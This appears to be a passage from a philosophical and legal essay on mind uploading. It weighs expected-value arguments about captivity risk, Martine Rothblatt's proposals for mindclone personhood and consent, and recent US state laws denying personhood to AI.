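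Agar doubts that a vastly enhanced mind would be worth at least a quarter more than an ordinary one. Most people prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million satisfies most of their wants. A long and healthy biological life would also satisfy most of them. He adds that a vastly enhanced mind might stop caring about its own children. Kurzweil could fairly reply that a mind millions of times more capable is worth at least that extra quarter, and no calculation will settle the disagreement.

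Kurzweil also expects uploads to persuade everyone that they are conscious. Agar answers that they would be just as persuasive if Searle were right and they were not conscious. Agar does not think gradual replacement helps either, since a person's consciousness might shrink unnoticed while the implants kept their behavior the same. Chalmers's argument against fading consciousness is a good reply, though it leaves some doubt.

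The wager's argument against uploading does not apply to Hayworth's patient. If his remaining life is worth 1 and a successful upload is worth 125, uploading is an excellent bet even with a 20 percent chance of failure. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for some people with terminal illnesses, and until medicine conquers ageing, everyone will eventually be in their position.

### A third outcome

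Agar and Hayworth both weigh survival against death. The four risks add another possible outcome, captivity worse than death, and an invented example shows how much difference this outcome makes.

A dying patient can upload or do nothing. Death counts as 0, a good year as +1 and a year of captivity as −1. Uploading gives her a 60 percent chance of a hundred good years and a 39 percent chance of death. In the remaining 1 percent of cases, a thief runs her in misery for 10,000 years of her own time, which would take ten calendar years on a computer a thousand times faster than a brain.

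If captivity were no worse than death, uploading would have an expected value of 60 percent of 100, or 60, and she should do it. Counting the 1 percent chance of captivity at −10,000 subtracts 100 and leaves −40, so she should refuse, even though the 39 percent chance of death alone would not be reason enough to. Her choice changes once the chance of captivity passes 0.6 percent.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that captivity lasts 10,000 years. If it lasted 1,000, uploading would still be worth 50 years. A reader might also distrust any method in which an unlikely horror outweighs everything else merely because it lasts long enough. But software, unlike a human prisoner, has no body that limits how long anyone can torment it.

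The example also assumes that the upload is the patient. If she thinks there is only a 50 percent chance of that, her expected gain and expected loss both halve, and the total is −20, so the bet is still a bad one. If the upload is certainly someone else, as Kurzweil says of You 2, the patient dies in every case and has nothing to gain or fear for herself. But she would be creating a person who faces the same odds, and if she cares about that person as much as herself, the total is still −40.

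If she survives by gradual replacement and the thief takes only a copy, her view of identity can reverse her choice. On Kurzweil's view, the copy is somebody else, so she keeps the whole expected gain of 60 and the copy bears the expected loss of 100. She then has a self-interested reason to upload, but concern for the copy is a reason not to. On Hayworth's view, she should fear for the copy as she fears for herself. On the branching view of identity, which Koene takes from Wiley, she has reason before any copying to care about every branch, although afterwards the free branch will not feel the captive branch's pain.

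Limiting the length of captivity would improve her prospects more than any theory of identity. If an upload could reliably shut itself down after one bad year, the third outcome would reduce the value of uploading by only 0.01, to 59.99. But even if an honest operator built in such a switch, a thief with full access could remove it before starting the copy.

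## Rothblatt: legal personhood for mindclones

An off switch that a thief can remove protects people only if someone outside the computer can stop the thief, and Martine Rothblatt wants the law to do that. Rothblatt, a lawyer who founded the satellite radio company Sirius and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, argued in *Virtually Human* (2014) that conscious software should have legal personhood, meaning that it could hold rights and duties. Her version of uploading makes the question of personhood more pressing because it needs no brain scan.

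### A person rebuilt from data

Rothblatt starts from a mindfile, the stored digital record of a person's words, images, memories and habits. Most people are already making one. She told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that it includes online purchases, emails, social media posts, ID card swipes and public surveillance. Software that she calls mindware would process the file. The journalist Rebecca Hiscott quotes the book's definition, in which mindware sets its "thinking and feeling parameters (like sliders in editing software)" to match the person. The result would be a mindclone, a conscious software copy of the person.

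Scanning a brain requires access to the brain itself, but a mindfile is spread across email providers, shops and phone companies. Any of them could try to build a mindclone from the part it holds, and the person might never find out. People already make cruder copies from personal data. JURIST's *Ghostbots, the Quest for Digital Immortality and the Law* (2022) describes a chatbot that the data scientist Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad made from his dead father's data so that his children could talk to their grandfather.

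Rothblatt's example is Bina48, a robotic head that Hanson Robotics built in the likeness of her wife, Bina, and that draws on a mindfile Bina created. The publisher of *Virtually Human* calls it "the world's most sentient robot" and credits it with spontaneous thoughts. Regalado (2014), in *Q&A with Futurist Martine Rothblatt*, describes it more modestly, as a head that moves its lips, runs conversational software and sometimes makes surprising remarks. Bina48 was a simulation of Bina, not an emulation. It could hold a conversation and give interviews, but neither ability shows that it felt anything or would have made Bina's decisions.

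A mindfile also has gaps. Rothblatt replies that everyone's memory does, and that Yiddish literature survives even if librarians have digitised only 98 percent of it. That is a fair answer about forgetting, but someone who has forgotten a childhood illness may still be more cautious because of it, whereas mindware would have to guess at anything the file omits.

### If a = b and b = c

Rothblatt sets out her identity argument in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Let *a* be a person's identity, *b* the key memories and characteristic patterns of thought that define it, and *c* a mindclone with the same memories and patterns. If a = b and b = c, then a = c, so the mindclone is the person. Unlike Kurzweil, Rothblatt applies the pattern view even while the original person is alive.

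The rule is valid, but *b* has two meanings. Two copies of a novel contain the same text, yet burning one leaves the other intact. Similarly, a brain and a mindclone could share one pattern while an operator torments only the mindclone. Rothblatt can answer that one person may be hurt in one place and comfortable in another, like someone with a burnt hand, but in that case the same mind feels the pain and decides what to do about it.

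Rothblatt's tolerance for inexact copies causes a separate difficulty, because resemblance, unlike equality, does not carry along a chain. Suppose each copy keeps a random 98 percent of the one before. Every copy would count as the same person as its neighbours, yet the thirty-fifth would keep only about half of the original. Rothblatt calls identity a "fuzzy cloud" that can be present to a greater or lesser extent. That may well be true, but then she cannot use equals signs to describe it.

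Rothblatt's argument is stronger in *Mindclone Technoselves*, a book chapter that defines a mindclone as a software mind that experts judge similar enough to its original for the two to share one identity. Under this definition, shared identity is a legal status, like marriage, and one can ask whether it would be a good one.

In *What Are Mindclones?* (2009), Rothblatt expects most people and their mindclones to synchronise constantly through a common mindfile. She expects some pairs to choose to live apart, but insists that even these remain one person permanently. She compares them to a friend who spends ten years in Ethiopia and then ten in China, and whom you still recognise. But that friend remembers both decades, whereas two minds living apart would each remember only their own experiences since the split.

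By 2012 Rothblatt had accepted that versions of one person could separate legally. *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person* (2012) considers someone who comes back after death in several versions. A court could issue new birth certificates, or cancel the death certificate on the ground that the person never really died. The versions would normally share one legal identity. If one of them wanted to separate, psychologists would certify that it had become "sufficiently differentiated", and the court would grant a split on the model of no-fault divorce. One version could also force the split on another. This is close to Koene's branching view, except that Rothblatt presumes unity and makes the version that wants to leave prove its case.

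### The tests, and what happens to those who fail

Rothblatt gives the legal procedure in her essay *What If the Mindware Is Buggy* (2010). A mindclone that wants its original's legal identity has to satisfy a government records agency on three points:

- The original swears that the mindclone has shown the same personality, memories and values for at least a year, and accepts that any reward or penalty for one falls on both.
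- The mindfile is large enough, and the government has certified the mindware as safe and effective, as it certifies drugs.
- Psychologists who have spent perhaps an hour a week with the pair, again for at least a year, confirm that they share an identity. The agency may choose to waive this.

Rothblatt took the one-year period from the assessments that she and other transgender people had to undergo before changing their documents. A person and mindclone who pass would share one vote and one jury summons, according to *Would You Clone Your Mind to Live Forever?*, The Escapist's review of her 2014 book.

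A conscious mind that fails, or is still waiting, is a "beman", Rothblatt's word for a software being that is not a copy of one existing person. Its creator has a parent's duties towards it, and neglecting, abandoning or killing it is a crime. It becomes a legal adult when the government is satisfied with its software and as many as three psychologists find it equivalent to an adult human. Rothblatt adds an expert panel for doubtful cases, which a beman could contact over the web if it felt trapped by its creator. A being below human level would get the limited protection that pets have.

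The Escapist reports that Rothblatt wants deleting a mindclone, or locking a beman behind a firewall, to carry the same penalties as abusing a human being. The 2010 essay makes an exception by letting the original painlessly end a mindclone that has gone wrong, because their shared identity lives on in the original. Doing the same to a beman would be murder. A mindclone therefore loses some protection by passing the tests. Rothblatt compares ending one's mindclone to suicide, but the comparison fails if the mindclone wants to live. To survive, it would have to win its no-fault split before the original acted.

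Rothblatt also lets others edit mindclones a good deal. In *Do We Need to Worry About Our Survival Versus the Mindclones?* (2010), guardians control the behaviour of mindclones that have no legal identity, and specialists try to fix dangerous ones with "neurocybersurgery". A court can lock up a dangerous person without changing his character, and Rothblatt doesn't explain why a mindclone should have less protection.

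### Consent before there is anyone to ask

Chomanski objected that uploads cannot agree to their own creation. Rothblatt answers in another IEET essay that newborn babies cannot agree to experimental treatment either, so their parents consent for them. She says an ethics committee could likewise consent for a future mind, provided it put that mind's interests ahead of the experiment. If someone asks for a mindclone of herself, Rothblatt thinks the request is enough consent, as it is for plastic surgery.

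Engineers would first build moral reasoning, then feelings that end in a "black box" with nobody to feel them, then the person's memories. There would be no subject who could suffer until they connected the parts, so they would need approval before briefly connecting even a small part of each. If instruments showed serious trouble, they would put the mind to sleep.

The order of these steps relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that pain without a self is not really suffered. If he is wrong, the suffering could begin a stage before anyone consults the committee. Rothblatt acknowledges a larger gap, in that she expects regulators to dismiss early experiments as "just code", leaving the first mindclones with little or no formal protection.

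In September 2003, lawyers at an International Bar Association conference in San Francisco held a mock trial in which a conscious computer sought an injunction to stop its owner from unplugging it. The Law Gazette reported that the audience, acting as jury, sided with the computer. Joseph McMenamin, who played the judge, overruled the jury but kept the power on pending an appeal. He explained, in remarks quoted by Natale (2007), that he doubted a court could give a computer standing, the right to bring a case, unless the legislature had created that right.

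Rothblatt argued the computer's side in a 2005 sequel, which she recounts in *Plaintiff's Brief* (2006). By then the computer, BINA48, had lost its appeals in California and transferred itself to Florida, where Rothblatt invoked the constitutional amendments that abolished slavery and guarantee equal protection. BINA48 had fled to another computer belonging to the same company, so it still depended on its operator.

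### Mindclones for everyone

Rothblatt expects mindclones to spread as mobile phones did, from a million sales in 1987 to about three billion owners in 2009. She gives two reasons in a further IEET essay. First, the cost per user falls as the number of users grows. Mindware that takes $1 billion to write costs a dollar each for a billion users and 50 cents each for two billion. Second, vendors want as many users as possible, since a social media site becomes more valuable with every person who joins.

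The arithmetic works for a one-time cost, but a conscious mindclone also needs its own computing power for as long as it lives, and that bill rises with every mindclone. The work of assessment grows too. Spending an hour a week with each of a billion pairs would take 52 billion hours a year, or about 29 million psychologists working 1,800 hours each. Rothblatt told Knowledge at Wharton that cyberpsychology would be "a huge profession", but it seems more likely that the interviews would become perfunctory, or that most mindclones would spend years waiting under somebody's guardianship.

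### A company copies a customer

Suppose a company has stored Dana's messages, photographs and calls for twenty years. It runs them through uncertified mindware without asking her. The result answers to her name and begs to be let out.

Dana could not easily have stopped this beforehand. Rothblatt would forbid the company to sell uncertified mindware, though she expects a black market. She accepts either the donor's informed consent to the use of a mindfile or a committee's consent, so a committee could apparently approve the project without Dana. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* proposes a stronger rule for digital replicas of real people. Individuals would have "dominion" over the data that makes up their digital identity, including a right to exclude others, and a replica that a corporation made of Dana would be hers to use, transfer or delete. Dana needs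 that right before the company starts the program, but if the copy turns out to be conscious, the same right would make her the owner of a person.

Under Rothblatt's scheme, nobody owns a conscious, human-level copy. As its creator, the company becomes the copy's parent, so the copy is in the care of the party that wronged it. Social services could step in, but the company could argue that the copy is a pet, since Rothblatt expects beings made with uncertified mindware generally to count as pets. This gives the company an incentive never to apply for certification. The expert panel could correct the classification if the copy reached the web, but the company controls its connection.

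Shared identity protects Dana in one way. Nobody can make her swear that the copy is her, and until she does, she isn't responsible for its debts or crimes. But she can't claim the copy in order to rescue it, because uncertified mindware fails the second test however closely the copy resembles her. Even with certified mindware, she would need the company's cooperation for a year of weekly interviews, and would then be liable for what the copy had done. If the copy ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would experience a 19-year wait between interviews. Giving custody of unauthorised copies to an independent guardian would be a small change to Rothblatt's scheme, and would remove much of the company's gain.

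### One-sided contracts

Legal scholars Marinotti and Lubin (2021), in *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, explore company power through the Amazon comedy *Upload*. Its hero, Nathan, accepts the terms of the company Horizen while dying on a hospital gurney, and so gives up his legal personhood and right to own property. Horizen owns anything he creates. His girlfriend holds the account and controls what he wears and eats, and if she stops paying, he can cease to exist.

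Marinotti and Lubin point out that under California law unequal bargaining power is not enough to void such a contract. Its terms must also be overly harsh or one-sided, and a court that doesn't regard Nathan as a person will not see his treatment as harsh.

Most of this supports Rothblatt, since Nathan's troubles begin when he loses the status she wants him to have. She told Regalado that she saw a high probability of "cyber-conscious slaves", because slavery is profitable. As a legal person, Nathan could sue, own his work and contest the terms. But he would still need someone to host him, and if Hanson is right about wages, he could be free and still always at risk of eviction over a single missed bill. Rothblatt's fallback is social services, which would have to pay for computing indefinitely.

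Marinotti and Lubin criticise the show's activists for campaigning for everyone's right to be uploaded while neglecting the rights of people already uploaded, which amounts to demanding entry to a labour camp. Rothblatt wants both kinds of right. But she relies on vendors to spread the technology, and they profit from more mindclones whether or not the mindclones have rights, so access will probably come before rights.

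### Can software be a person at all?

Belrose, a former AI researcher, rejects personhood for software outright in *AIs are not people* (2026), arguing that software cannot be conscious because anyone can copy, reset and repeat it, while a living creature's experience is irreversible. Belrose seems to mistake a vulnerability for an absence of feeling. Human patients would still feel pain if doctors learned to restore their brains to last week's state.

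Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, though they do not rule out artificial consciousness. They also argue that even a conscious AI system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because such systems increasingly work as swarms. Rothblatt, by contrast, would welcome a person who exists in many places at once. The argument about architecture is harder for her to answer than for advocates of emulation, since mindware need not resemble a brain at all.

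Rothblatt's remedy is to interview the software for a year. She told Regalado that if it persuaded psychiatrists in that time that it was conscious, it should be "treated as a human". But a mindfile is well suited to teaching a program to sound like someone, so a program that feels nothing might pass. It would be harder for such a program to pass if the examiners also studied how it worked.

### What state laws would do to a mindclone

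McMenamin left the question of standing to the legislature, and two American states have since answered it. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) bars granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts and other government bodies to grant or "recognize" personhood for a similar list. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, quotes the Utah sponsor's summary: "It identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it." Corporations, however, remain legal persons in both states. Liebman concludes that the line such laws draw is political and not supported by the leading theories of legal personhood, and urges judges not to leave these questions to legislatures. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional.

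Neither statute defines artificial intelligence. A court would probably apply the term to a mindclone because it is software built from data, but Rothblatt's identity argument offers a way around the statutes. Nextgov's *Could We All Have Cyber Doppelgängers in the Future?* (2015) reports her prediction that mindclones will claim to be the people they continue, with "a right to continue our activity as citizens". A lawyer for Dana's authorised mindclone could say that the client is Dana, who has been a person since birth, so the court need not grant anything new. Idaho's wording leaves a little room for this argument and Utah's ban on recognising personhood leaves less, but in either state the judge would first have to accept that a = c.

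The Ohio General Assembly's pending *H. B. No. 469* (2025) would close the gap by declaring all AI systems nonsentient, whatever the evidence, and barring them from owning property. It defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" and produce outputs by computation, which covers a mindclone and very probably a whole brain emulation too. A House committee held three hearings in October and November 2025 but had not sent the bill on by April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. Missouri legislators have drafted a similar *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*.

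The Ohio bill would have one advantage for Dana over Rothblatt's scheme, because the company that made and ran the copy would be liable for the harm the copy did, and no oath could shift that liability to her. The copy itself would have no claim. The bill counts anyone who creates, controls or operates an AI system as its owner, so the company would own the copy and keep the copy's earnings.
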